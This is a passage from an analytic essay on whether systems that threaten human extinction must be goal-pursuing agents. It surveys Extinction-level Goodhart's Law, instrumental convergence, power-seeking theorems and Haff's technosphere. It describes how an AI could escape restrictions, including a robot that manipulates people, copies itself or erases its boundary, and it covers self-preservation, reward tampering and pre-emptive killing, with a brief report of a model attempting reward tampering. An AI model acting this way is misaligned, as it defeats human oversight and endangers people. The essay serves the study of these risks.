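# Whether self-reinforcing technological systems that threaten human extinction are intelligent agents pursuing goals

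## The question and its terms

Several arguments about human extinction describe a system that pursues a goal without limit, grows stronger by doing so, and wipes out humanity as a result. Most recent versions concern artificial intelligence (AI), but the system ranges from a single computer program to the world economy. Writers disagree about whether such a system would have to be an intelligent agent, meaning something that selects its actions because of the outcomes they lead to. They also disagree about whether the answer matters.

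The answer could matter a good deal for prevention. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single agent is the cause, and compares two interventions. Someone who blames the agents would try to give each of them a strong preference against human extinction, while someone who blames the competition between them would try to reduce the competitive pressure, since fixing one company leaves the pressure on all the others. Critch wants both interventions and thinks both are arguably necessary.

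*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) gives the most compact careful statement of the argument. It uses the name Extinction-level Goodhart's Law for the hypothesis that almost any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, results in human extinction. Goodhart's Law comes from economics and holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the familiar example of a company that wants its content recommender to benefit users but measures success by the time they spend on the platform, so content that leaves people angry or addicted scores well. The extinction version involves the same gap between what people meant and what they specified, but in a far more powerful system. According to the argument, people cannot specify exactly everything they care about, and almost anything in the environment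 can be used as a resource for a goal that leaves something out. Humans need that environment to live, and a powerful enough agent will find its way around whatever restrictions its makers impose.

Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. They assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation and leave open whether anyone could build one, so growth is not among their premises. In other versions of the argument, growth explains where so much power might come from. For example, resources that serve the goal may also help to acquire more resources, or AI systems may improve AI systems, with each improvement helping to produce the next (recursive self-improvement). A system could pursue a goal to the end without growing, or grow without having a goal.

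### What "system" can mean

Kovarik and colleagues argue only about AI that is itself an agent. But they list governments, organisations, and cultural and economic pressures among the other powerful optimisers in such an agent's environment. If all of these count as optimisers, it is no longer obvious what "the system" in the outline refers to.

The system may be a single AI. For example, a traveller asks an assistant program to book a flight, and the program searches for flights, compares them and pays for one. Levine remarks that when the program books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

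An agent may be a firm, or a group of AIs working together. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a firm that sets its product's price to maximise profit. Perhaps no single employee worked out the price, because one department estimated demand, another knew the costs, and the price came out of a meeting.

The system may also be an economy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, mostly acting from self-interest, maintain a complicated chain of production and transport. Nobody runs the whole chain. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats culture and the state as similar large systems, and some writers go further and treat all human technology, and the people who operate it, as one system.

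People can easily switch between these meanings partway through an argument. A firm selects its prices to make a profit, but this gives no reason to think that its market selects anything. People can also make the reverse mistake. An industry may move steadily towards replacing its workers with machines although no company in it aims to do so, and someone who looked only at the companies' aims would miss the trend.

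### Agents, goals and intelligence

Kenton and colleagues explain agency by contrasting the price-setting firm with a rock. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as any valve, but it is not there because it stops the water. The rock would stay as it was if someone widened the pipe, while the firm would probably change its price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. An agent's behaviour, like the firm's pricing, depends on what its actions would bring about.

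A goal is the outcome, or the ranking of outcomes, that a system's behaviour is directed at. Mathematical work often writes it as a utility function, *u*: *S* → ℝ, which gives every possible state of the world in the set *S* a number, and the agent tries to reach states with high numbers. Whether an agent is safe depends on its beliefs as well as its goals. Levine observes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, but also that a drone with the harmless goal of delivering a pizza will set it down in traffic if a mislabelled map leads it to believe that a highway is the customer's address.

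*Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) defines intelligence as a combination of how much an agent knows about the world and how rationally it chooses actions to meet its goal. This definition presupposes an agent, so someone who adopts it cannot infer from the cleverness of markets that they are agents.

None of these definitions includes consciousness or ill will. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, as their central thesis, that a catastrophe through AI does not require a conscious or hostile machine, or any intention to harm. They also distinguish intelligence from power. A system may excel at mathematics or software engineering but have little influence outside the setting where people use it, so anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to explain how ability leads to action in the world.

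### Optimisation and growth

Optimisation is a broader idea than agency. *The ground of optimization* (Flint 2020) defines an optimising system as a physical process in which some part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of end states, from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances along the way. A marble in a bowl appears to qualify, because it comes to rest at the bottom wherever in the bowl it is released, even if it is nudged as it rolls. Flint does not assume an engine or mind that does the optimising from outside. He considers only where the marble and bowl, taken together, tend to go.

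A self-reinforcing process produces results that speed up or strengthen the process itself. Engineers call this positive feedback, as opposed to negative feedback, in which a change sets off something that counteracts it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing loop in the labour market. If firms and workers expect machines to take over a task, they invest less in training people to do it, and the shortage of trained people makes machines more likely to take it over.

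*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses bank runs to illustrate how a belief can make itself true. Customers think a bank is about to fail, so they withdraw their money, and the withdrawals bring the bank down even if its finances were sound. Each customer is an agent with the goal of saving their own deposit, and none of them wants the bank to fail. The run itself has no evident goal, and the customers' goals do not combine to give it one.

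Three simpler cases show how far these properties come apart.

- A thermostat brings a room back to its set temperature after someone opens a window, so it corrects itself. It does this no more strongly in its tenth year than in its first.
- A forest fire grows by its own results, because burning wood heats and ignites the wood beside it. It ends in ash wherever it starts, which looks a little like a target, but if rain or a firebreak stops it, nothing brings it back on course.
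- A chess program selects moves because they lead towards checkmate, and it finds a new plan when its opponent spoils the old one. Winning adds nothing to it. After a thousand games it has the same code and the same hardware, unless someone has set it to train on the games.

More worrying systems would combine these features. An AI company might sell a model, spend the revenue on research and sell a better model. It would then have a goal and grow by pursuing it. But it may equally be the whole industry that grows, while the separate firms have the goals and others do the correcting, such as investors who move their money when a firm slows down. The outline at the beginning must either show that one system combines goal, persistence and growth, or explain how they work together when they are spread across several systems.

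### Extinction and loss of control

The last step of the outline, in which humanity dies, also covers more than one claim. Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish it from two other outcomes. In irreversible collapse, people survive but have permanently lost the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and well off but have lost any real influence over where civilisation is going and any realistic way to regain it. Evidence for one of these outcomes does not establish another. Human populations live far apart and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that wrecked the world's institutions would not kill everyone without some further mechanism.

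Much of the writing about economies and institutions argues that humanity could lose control, which would not require anyone to die. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine what kind of future people live in. Humanity can lose that capacity gradually, through many local decisions to hand over tasks, even when many of those decisions are individually rational. In extreme scenarios, it may never regain that capacity.

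Kulveit and colleagues show how the two claims connect. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because they depended on human work and thought, and that this support for human interests weakens as AI replaces both. They conclude that the result is permanent disempowerment. They then infer that, because this loss would be global and permanent and human flourishing takes substantial resources, it "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes".

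The strength of that inference depends on the kind of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, the economy grows and people may live comfortably on investments or state payments, but their share of economic influence shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive. Only absolute disempowerment comes near extinction, and even then one would have to explain why it would kill the last survivors. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which reserves "strict" loss of control for uncontainable harm of the greatest severity, notably extinction, allows that there may not be many ways to reach such an outcome.

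Other authors do describe a path to human extinction. In Critch's stories, automated companies trade with one another until they need nothing from people, and they gradually use up or destroy arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. A story like this makes that outcome imaginable, but it cannot show that it is likely.

Whether a system is an agent may matter more for extinction than for disempowerment. Kovarik and colleagues set out an argument that people would probably object to what an agent was doing to their environment, which could give it a reason to kill them pre-emptively. A market that is not an agent has no such reason. If it killed everyone, that would be a side effect of exhausting or redirecting what people need to live. Anyone arguing that such a market threatens extinction therefore has to show that this side effect would leave no survivors.

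### Four views and where they part

On one view, the danger is an artificial agent, an AI that pursues a badly specified goal at humanity's expense. On a second, the whole economic or technological system is an agent, with goals that nobody inside it chose. On a third, represented by Critch, the process as a whole need not be an agent, because competitive pressure can take control away from people and then drive them extinct, whichever companies or machines carry out the steps. On a fourth, represented by Jedlička, people and institutions remain the agents, and accounts that attribute agency to technology underestimate how people interpret, resist and redirect it.

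Some of these views are compatible. Critch compares agent-based and process-based accounts to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body without contradicting each other. Proponents of these views still disagree, however, and three of their disagreements recur throughout the debate.

One question is what makes an optimising process an agent. Researchers disagree even about thermostats. Levine puts them at the bottom of a scale of agency that rises through chess engines to human beings, while *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) excludes them because they cannot adapt when their actions start to have different effects. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) doubts that the question can be settled without further assumptions, since every system with outputs can be understood as if it had a goal.

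Writers also disagree over whether self-reinforcement amounts to pursuing a goal. Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps the world moving towards faster production, which sounds close to goal pursuit, but he declines to call the process an agent. Jedlička doubts that such loops would run unopposed, objecting that gradual scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that reinforces the risk.

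The remaining disagreement is over when a group acts as one agent. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of AI agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Levine, another AI agent, not a human, had given them their goal. One could count them as a single agent made of many parts, or as several hundred separate agents with the same goal.

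## The view that an artificial agent completing its goal would cause extinction

On this view, the danger is a powerful AI whose goal leaves out something people depend on. Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends two claims, one about the goals an intelligent machine could have and one about the means it would use.

### Goals and means

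Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent has for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. A machine could use that skill to cure a disease or to count the grains of sand on a beach.

An AI whose goal is to count sand could plan extremely well even if it were irrational in some richer sense, or blind to morality, and its effect on the world depends on how well it plans. Bostrom can give this reply to the objection that anything clever enough to run the world would notice that counting sand is pointless. Müller and Cannon, whose reply Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) discuss in *Artificial Intelligence*, think that only a system able to reflect on its goals and change them would threaten humanity, and that such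 a system would not keep an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues respond that some people in history seem to have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way.

The thesis concerns what is possible in principle. Bostrom says explicitly that it does not imply that every combination of intelligence and goals is easy to build, so nobody can infer from it which goals real systems will have. It implies only that good intentions do not come automatically with intelligence.

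His second claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Bostrom lists staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine whose goal is to calculate the decimals of pi will calculate no more of them if someone switches it off or gives it another goal, and will calculate more if it has more computers. In many situations it would therefore have reason to acquire resources without limit and to remove threats. People might be threats, and they are physical resources. If the machine came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity than from cooperating, it would stop cooperating.

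Bostrom argues that an agent's reasons to seek more intelligence and resources depend on its situation. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and an agent among rivals of similar power may lose more than it gains by expanding. An agent has the strongest reason to acquire resources without limit when it has no serious rivals and already has the technology to turn raw matter into whatever it needs.

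### From an imperfect goal to extinction

The argument that Kovarik and colleagues set out for Extinction-level Goodhart's Law has four premises, labelled A1 to A4, each with a reason attached.

A1 is that any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" rest on abstractions that are hard to ground in physics and so hard to define formally. For an AI trained to maximise the number of smiling humans, filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling humans might satisfy the specification even better. Engineers have met milder versions of this problem. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game and steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Even a correct reward can produce the wrong goal. Another system, trained to collect virtual apples and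 avoid monsters, learned to collect shields and kept doing so in places with no monsters.

Developers can also let people correct a system as it learns, for example by training it on their ratings of its answers. Kovarik and colleagues consider such methods promising, but they note that a system trained this way for long enough is in effect maximising human approval, which is another target that could differ from what people want.

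A1 is easy to accept in a weak form, since hardly anyone expects perfection. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) asks how much imperfection would cause a disaster. People's values differ, and most people would not consider a future shaped by someone else's values equivalent to extinction. She also doubts that machines that learn from examples make the drastic omissions found in thought experiments. Image generators, for example, almost never leave the nose off a face, though a person drawing from memory might.

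I think the comparison with faces is less reassuring than it looks. An image generator produces typical faces, close to the examples it learned from. An optimiser that searches for whatever scores highest is likely to end up far from those examples, where a small error in the score can matter most. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that the more computation an AI can use for planning, the more it may amplify a slight ambiguity in its instructions. Still, Grace is right that nobody knows how close is close enough.

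According to A2, an agent with a mis-specified goal and no further constraints has an incentive to take its surroundings apart for resources. For example, making as many pictures of smiling humans as possible could mean taking apart much of the Earth, even though the pictures themselves would be harmless.

A3 is that such disruption, taken to the extreme, kills everyone, either because it destroys what people need to live or because the agent kills them first to prevent interference. The agent might instead confine people, but Kovarik and colleagues compare this to jailing a criminal, which takes more resources than executing one. An AI that still preferred confinement would already share much of human morality, which is hard to reconcile with A1.

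A4 deals with prevention. People could try to give the agent exactly the right goal, which A1 rules out, or they could restrict what it does. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a powerful robot that is useful for answering hard questions but known to seek power. Its makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot might get round this in several ways:

- It could persuade a person to act for it, or give advice on global warming that also raises international tension, until people depend on it enough to let it out.
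- It could build a helper robot out of its own parts, or copy its program to a nearby computer.
- It could damage its cameras so that it no longer sees the circle, or rub out the chalk.
- It could discover some way of manipulating people that its makers had never thought of.

The argument works only if A1, A2 and A3 are all true, but only one of these escape routes has to work, which makes A4 hard to refute by improving any single safeguard. But chalk is a very weak safeguard, so we cannot learn from the example how much ability an agent would need to defeat a good one.

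Kovarik and colleagues call their hypothesis the "weak version" of the law because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. They take no position on whether it is true, and they do not attempt a quantitative version, which would estimate how much optimisation it takes to cause extinction and how this depends on the goal. Someone who thinks no machine will ever come near the limit can accept the weak version and still expect no catastrophe.

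### Paperclips, and goals that can be completed

Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Each extra paperclip counts as much as the last, so the AI always has a use for more metal, energy and space. It would stop only when it had nothing left to convert, and long before then it would have used up the resources people need to survive.

Bostrom argued in his later book *Superintelligence* (2014) that giving the machine a goal it can complete would not remove the danger, because the machine can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. Suppose its utility is 1 if exactly one million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. An extra paperclip would spoil the result, but the machine may have miscounted, or its memories may be false. Further checking always makes success a little more probable, so it always has higher expected utility than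 stopping. In the 2012 paper the number was 32, and *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the book's chapter on the subject, gives the same argument for ten.

If the machine assigns probability *p* to there being exactly a million paperclips, stopping now has expected utility *p*. If another round of checking would find and repair half of the remaining possible errors, checking raises expected utility to *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. This is greater than *p* whenever *p* is less than 1, and halving the possible errors never brings *p* to 1, so the machine never stops checking.

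The result changes if checking has any downside. Suppose the machine starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of having failed. The first check adds 1/2,000 to the probability of success, the second adds 1/4,000, and the tenth adds slightly less than one in a million. If each check also lowers expected utility by one in a million, the machine makes nine checks and stops.

Bostrom's claim applies only if there is no relevant downside for the agent and no alternative with higher expected utility. For a machine that values only paperclips, using up electricity or other people's land is not a downside, but losing the paperclips is. If it seized a steelworks to build better counting equipment, people might fight back and destroy both the machine and its paperclips. For an AI of moderate power, this risk would surely outweigh a one-in-a-million gain in certainty. The risk shrinks as the machine becomes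 harder to stop, and it might disappear if nobody could resist the machine. The argument about endless checking therefore fits the weak version, which assumes unlimited power, much better than it fits a forecast about the next generation of AI systems.

Designers could also bound the goal with a deadline or a confidence threshold. A deadline would make plans that take decades to pay off useless. In Grace's example, someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game should not spend the time accumulating resources to invest in better chess. A confidence threshold would let the machine stop once it was, for example, 99.9% sure of success. However, this would not exclude extreme plans, since taking over the world's factories might also produce 99.9% confidence. The designers would still have to specify which of the sufficient plans the machine should choose.

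A1 also applies to a penalty for using resources, because the penalty is another specification and may overlook resources that a helper machine uses on the agent's behalf. I think this is a serious difficulty, but it doesn't prove that every bounded goal is deadly. The hypothesis covers "virtually any" goal, which allows exceptions, and developers do not choose goals at random. If some of the exceptions are useful and easy to build, the hypothesis could be true and still matter little in practice.

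### A machine that rewrites its own goal

Menezes (2016) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*. He argues that a sufficiently intelligent designed machine would find a way to set its own utility function permanently to infinity, and would then do nothing.

Menezes's example is a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three grid. The machine scores 100 − *n* if the tiles are in order after *n* moves, and −*n* if they are not. The starting position in his example takes two moves to solve, so the best possible score is 98. Menezes then lets the machine replace its scoring rule with one that gives infinity for every arrangement, so it can get the highest possible score without moving a tile. He argues that no safeguard would prevent this for ever, since a superhuman intelligence could by definition find ways round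 a human design.

The difficulty is which rule the machine uses to decide whether to make the change. If it spends its first move rewriting the rule and then stops, the grid is still disordered and its score under the original rule is −1. An agent that judges the future by its present goal would reject that option and solve the puzzle. Bostrom counts keeping one's present goals among the convergent means for the same reason. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has reason to prevent any change that would remove that goal.

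Menezes's conclusion applies better to a machine whose real aim is a high reading on its own score. Such machines may well be possible, since Bengio and colleagues report that an AI developer has observed a model trying and failing to tamper with its reward. But they do not expect a machine that succeeded to be harmless. If reward keeps arriving over time, the machine has to keep running to collect it, and they cite a result that preserving itself while tampering with its reward is the optimal strategy where this is feasible. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that such an AI might transform the Earth to secure its survival or to run many fast copies of itself. The machine would become inert only if its score stayed infinite whatever happened next, even if it were switched off.

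Even if Menezes is right that a designed machine eventually stops acting, it could be dangerous before then. He accepts that the usual dangers apply to machines above human level that cannot yet defeat the protection around their utility function, and he concludes that better protection makes a designed machine more dangerous. He also exempts systems that arise through evolution, because selection favours those that persist. A designed machine might start an evolutionary process before it stopped acting.

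### Why the argument is hard to test

Nobody can safely test a claim about extinction by trying it out, so Kovarik and colleagues ask what a theoretical model would need to test their argument. They look at the reason behind each premise and require the model to include whatever that reason refers to. For example, a model used to test the claim that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves must include the Moon's motion.

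This gives four conditions, NC1 to NC4.

| Condition | What the model must contain | A model that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | Human concerns made up of simpler parts, not built in as basic elements | A game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| NC2 | Surroundings that an agent can modify or dismantle almost anywhere | Virtual conference software full of inert objects |
| NC3 | Outcomes that represent human extinction | A racing game in which the worst event is a crashed boat |
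| NC4 | At least one route round restrictions | A version of Earth built in the computer game Minecraft |

A model can meet NC4 if it includes other agents or powerful optimising processes that react to what the AI does. It can also do so if the AI can copy itself, if the restrictions on the AI are part of the environment it acts on, or if the environment behaves in ways its designer did not know about. Kovarik and colleagues add the general requirement that someone must have designed or chosen the model as a reasonably accurate picture of the thing under study.

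A rigorous argument also requires a setting in which an outstanding team of experts can find near-optimal strategies for the goals in question and prove that they are near-optimal. Simple decision problems and some variants of poker meet this requirement. The real world does not, although it meets all the other conditions.

Each condition makes a model more complicated and harder to solve. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suspect that any model rich enough to test the argument may be too complex to analyze rigorously. Experiments are only a partial solution, because the informative ones might require increasingly powerful AI, whose safety is in doubt. Kovarik and colleagues do not claim to have proved that testing the argument is impossible. Researchers might break the question into parts and study each in a manageable model, or run experiments in environments too complex to solve.

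If they are right, we can learn little about whether the argument is sound from a simple model, whether nobody dies in it or an AI strips the world of its resources. Researchers on power-seeking have relied on several models of roughly the second kind.

### From useful power to the pursuit of power

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims about instrumental convergence that are easy to confuse. The first is that certain things, such as power, would make many goals easier to achieve. The second, which does not follow from the first, is that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The argument for catastrophe also needs a third claim, that many agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

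An agent with several goals does not necessarily do whatever is most useful for some of them at the expense of all the others. Thorstad has no doubt that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

Thorstad criticizes, among other things, a set of mathematical results known as power-seeking theorems. In an early example, Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagine a universe divided into regions full of bits, and an agent that assigns each region a weight. The agent can burn bits in one region for energy and use the energy to improve another. The agent strips any region to which it gives no weight. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, and asks why the designers would not give a large weight to the region where people live.

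Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the agent would arrange even a heavily weighted region to suit its own measure of value, which is unlikely to match complicated human preferences. This repeats A1. Thorstad answers that the theorem doesn't support this part of their case, and I think he is right. Their argument that the agent is dangerous depends on an assumption about human values, which they would have to defend separately.

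Turner and colleagues (2021) show that, for most ways of assigning rewards, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Shutdown leaves no options, so most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep in many different ways. By the same counting method, most agents would choose Dreamland and never leave. If a sophisticated agent would recognise that these states are nearly equivalent, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Otherwise, developers could easily make the agent harmless by giving it a Dreamland to enter.

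The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has given a fuller version of the argument, which Thorstad reproduces in six steps. Powerful agentic AI becomes feasible by 2070, people have strong incentives to build it, and aligned systems turn out to be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over people, they gain enough to disempower humanity as a whole, and the outcome is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith requires the systems to have agentic planning and strategic awareness as well as raw skill. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to reach objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that the model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining and keeping power over people would achieve. A chess program plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model contains only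 the board.

Carlsmith's two conditions explain how an AI could notice that power is useful, but not whether it would care enough about other things to not seek it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines how much we can predict about this without knowing the agent's goal.

Tarsney describes a situation by the set of lotteries an agent can bring about in it, where a lottery assigns a probability to every possible outcome. An agent with more power can choose from a wider range of lotteries. To represent ignorance about the agent's goal, he gives it a random utility function, which favours no outcome in advance and rules out only complete indifference. The agent maximises expected utility. If option A offers every lottery that option B does and others too, such an agent is more likely than not to choose A. If A extends B's range in every direction, it chooses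 A with probability 1. Survival usually has this kind of advantage over destruction, since an agent that survives can still do nothing.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict, for every choice, which option a random agent will tend to prefer. His proof uses a choice with four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent eliminate one outcome and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers A, which gives it an expected value of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that finds only one outcome worth having prefers B, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3. Each option gives the agent a different kind of power, and predicting which kind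 it will want requires knowing something about its goal.

The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent could gain absolute power, because it could then bring about whichever outcome it likes best, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is more predictable in an AI with a good chance of gaining such power, unless it already expects to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice too much to get it. In a world of many powerful competitors, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what an AI will do.

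This answers part of Thorstad's objection. Agents do tend to seek what is useful to them, and the tendency is strongest in an agent that could plausibly overcome everyone else, which is the case the extinction argument needs. Tarsney adds that even a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. But he does not claim that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals, and developers will train them on human material for human purposes. An AI that valued people's welfare as Thorstad does could have every opportunity to take over and still decline, so whether power-seeking leads to catastrophe still depends on how badly A1 goes wrong.

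### Systems that only tend towards an outcome

Tarsney's result and Bostrom's arguments about endless checking both concern agents that maximise expected utility. Grace questions whether advanced AI will be this kind of agent. She points out that exact maximisation is computationally intractable, so every physical system falls short of it. She calls systems that push towards a goal without being utility maximisers "pseudo-agents", a category that ranges from thermostats to people and beyond.

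She imagines a household robot built from an enormous number of "if X, then Y" rules, such as "if in the hallway, then move north" and "if in the kitchen with hands by legs, then raise hands". With enough well-chosen rules, the robot might tidy the house reliably without ever searching for new ways to make houses tidy. It would have no reason to take over a factory, and it wouldn't tend to turn itself into a system that had such a reason.

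One reply is that such systems would change over time. According to coherence arguments, an agent with inconsistent preferences can end up worse off by its own standards, so it has reason to make them consistent and become more like a maximiser. Grace doubts that this happens reliably. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices the inconsistency about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences still run in a circle. Tarsney assumes expected utility maximisation, but he is also sceptical that this pressure turns every well-optimised agent into a maximiser.

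A stronger reply is Carlsmith's economic argument, summarised by Bales and colleagues, that systems which pursue goals competently are very useful for complicated real-world work, so developers may build them on purpose, or training may produce them unintentionally. Grace agrees that delegating strategy to a machine is valuable, but she expects customers to want systems that stop short of full maximisation, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. If small errors in a maximiser's goal are as destructive as the argument assumes, they should cause smaller problems first and put buyers off.

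In 2022, Grace described a possible future in which economic demand was mainly for tools that turn inputs into outputs. By 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that the leading AI companies were focusing on generalist agents that would plan and act across almost all the tasks people do, which counts against that future. It does not show that the new agents maximise anything, since a system can carry out long plans and still respect limits that a pure maximiser would treat as obstacles. But Grace thinks people may already be close enough to maximisers to be alarming, so a system would not have to be a pure maximiser to be dangerous, though how close it would have to be is an open question.

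### Where the argument needs an agent

A1 doesn't require an agent, because it concerns the target, and people who steer any process by an imperfect measure can steer it wrong. The physical part of A3 doesn't require an agent either, because people die without food or breathable air, regardless of what used them up.

A2 depends only partly on the system being an agent. Only an agent can have an incentive to acquire resources, as Kovarik and colleagues put it, but an optimising system without incentives could still destroy farmland if the end states it moves towards contain none. Instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with almost any goal have a use for resources, gives a general reason to expect this of agents. For other optimising systems, we would have to find out which end states each one moves towards.

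Agency matters most when people try to resist. A system can kill people to prevent them from interfering only if it can foresee their objections, which is close to what Carlsmith means by strategic awareness. The robot in the chalk circle also plans its escape. Blind search can defeat restrictions too, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, but it usually needs many attempts, and it cannot behave well for years while waiting for a better opportunity. Even so, Kovarik and colleagues expect a model of extinction through wider social processes to need some of the same conditions, such as complex human goals and a world that can be dismantled.

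Bengio and colleagues therefore propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in the world. It could also check the proposed actions of AI agents. They recognize that agency might emerge unintentionally during training, so part of their design is meant to prevent it, for example by keeping the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the real world.

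## The view that the whole technological or economic system is an agent

Bengio and colleagues propose building an AI that only makes predictions. If the economy that builds and uses this AI is itself an agent, their proposal would leave a dangerous agent in place. Some writers have argued that the economy is an agent, though they draw its boundaries differently. A geologist argues that all the world's technology is an agent, a computer scientist says the same of corporations, and a philosopher says it of capitalism.

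### The technosphere

The geologist Peter Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, treats the world's people and their technology as one physical system, comparable to the atmosphere or the biosphere. It includes farm soils, transistors, legal treatises, armies and most human beings. He defines a system as a collection of parts that consumes energy and that observers can pick out because the parts move in an organised way. Nobody designed this system, which grew through positive feedback with only piecemeal planning.

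Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, had earlier set out six rules for how the technosphere works. Four of them concern scale:

- Inaccessibility: large parts of the technosphere cannot directly influence the people in them. A tax authority, for example, reaches a taxpayer only through a letter, a website or an official.
- Impotence: most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems. One driver who stays at home does not change a city's traffic.
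- Reciprocity: a person can interact directly only with systems of their own size, such as a bank clerk or a cash machine, and not with the banking system.
- Control: a person cannot control a technological system that has more possible behaviours than the person has.

Haff supports this last idea by citing the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. If a machine can fail in ten ways that each need a different response, and its operator has only four responses, six kinds of failure will go uncorrected. Haff thinks the technosphere can behave in more ways than any would-be controller knows about, and he infers that it is largely beyond human control. But people rarely need to control everything a system does. A fuse, for example, can behave in far fewer ways than the wiring of a house, yet it still prevents one kind of fire.

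The other two rules describe how people and the technosphere depend on each other. Most people must do at least some work that keeps the technosphere running (the rule of performance), and the technosphere must provide most people with surroundings in which they can survive and function (the rule of provision). For example, a nurse helps keep a hospital open and lives on food and clean water that other people's work supplies.

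Haff later added a Rule of Agency, according to which every system has the intrinsic purpose of ensuring its own survival. He calls this purpose an emergent physical property and denies that it implies consciousness or intention. Under his restated rule of provision, a system acts to make sure that its parts do their share, and the technosphere may enable, compel, constrain or reward people to that end. The 2014 version required the technosphere to keep most people alive and functioning, while the later one requires it to keep them useful, which could turn out to be different.

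In a published conversation with Hörl, Haff compares people to molecules carried by a wave. He says the system runs itself and is "trying to survive", but also that it depends completely on human beings.

The danger Haff describes comes from growth. He expects the technosphere to consume more and more energy, because while reserves are plentiful, energy use can rise in more ways than it can stay level. People need some of this growth, for example to build a global health network or prepare for pandemics. But it also brings side effects such as new pathogens, cyber weapons and climate change. If these arrive faster than people can adapt, people will no longer be able to do the work that keeps the technosphere running. It will then lose its coherence and its ability to sustain human well-being.

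Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017) object in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis* that Haff takes an extreme position on how little people can do. They argue that his account appears incompatible with the humanistic view behind the United Nations' sustainable development goals. Haff replies that physical necessity limits which of those goals anyone can achieve. This fairly answers that part of the criticism, since his account could be true even if it is unwelcome.

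The alternative that Donges and colleagues propose is harder to answer. Haff sorts things into three layers: smaller than a person, roughly human-sized, and larger. Donges and colleagues instead propose complex adaptive networks, in which people and technologies respond to one another. They would also model technology, culture and the natural environment as evolving together, each changing the conditions for the others. In a network, influence depends more on connections than on size, so a single engineer can affect every phone maker by writing a standard they all adopt.

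Haff could reply that the engineer still works through colleagues and documents of human size, and that his rule of impotence covers only "most humans". But if a few well-placed people can redirect a large system this way, Haff's rules give no reason to think the new direction must serve the system's survival.

### Does everything that lasts have a purpose?

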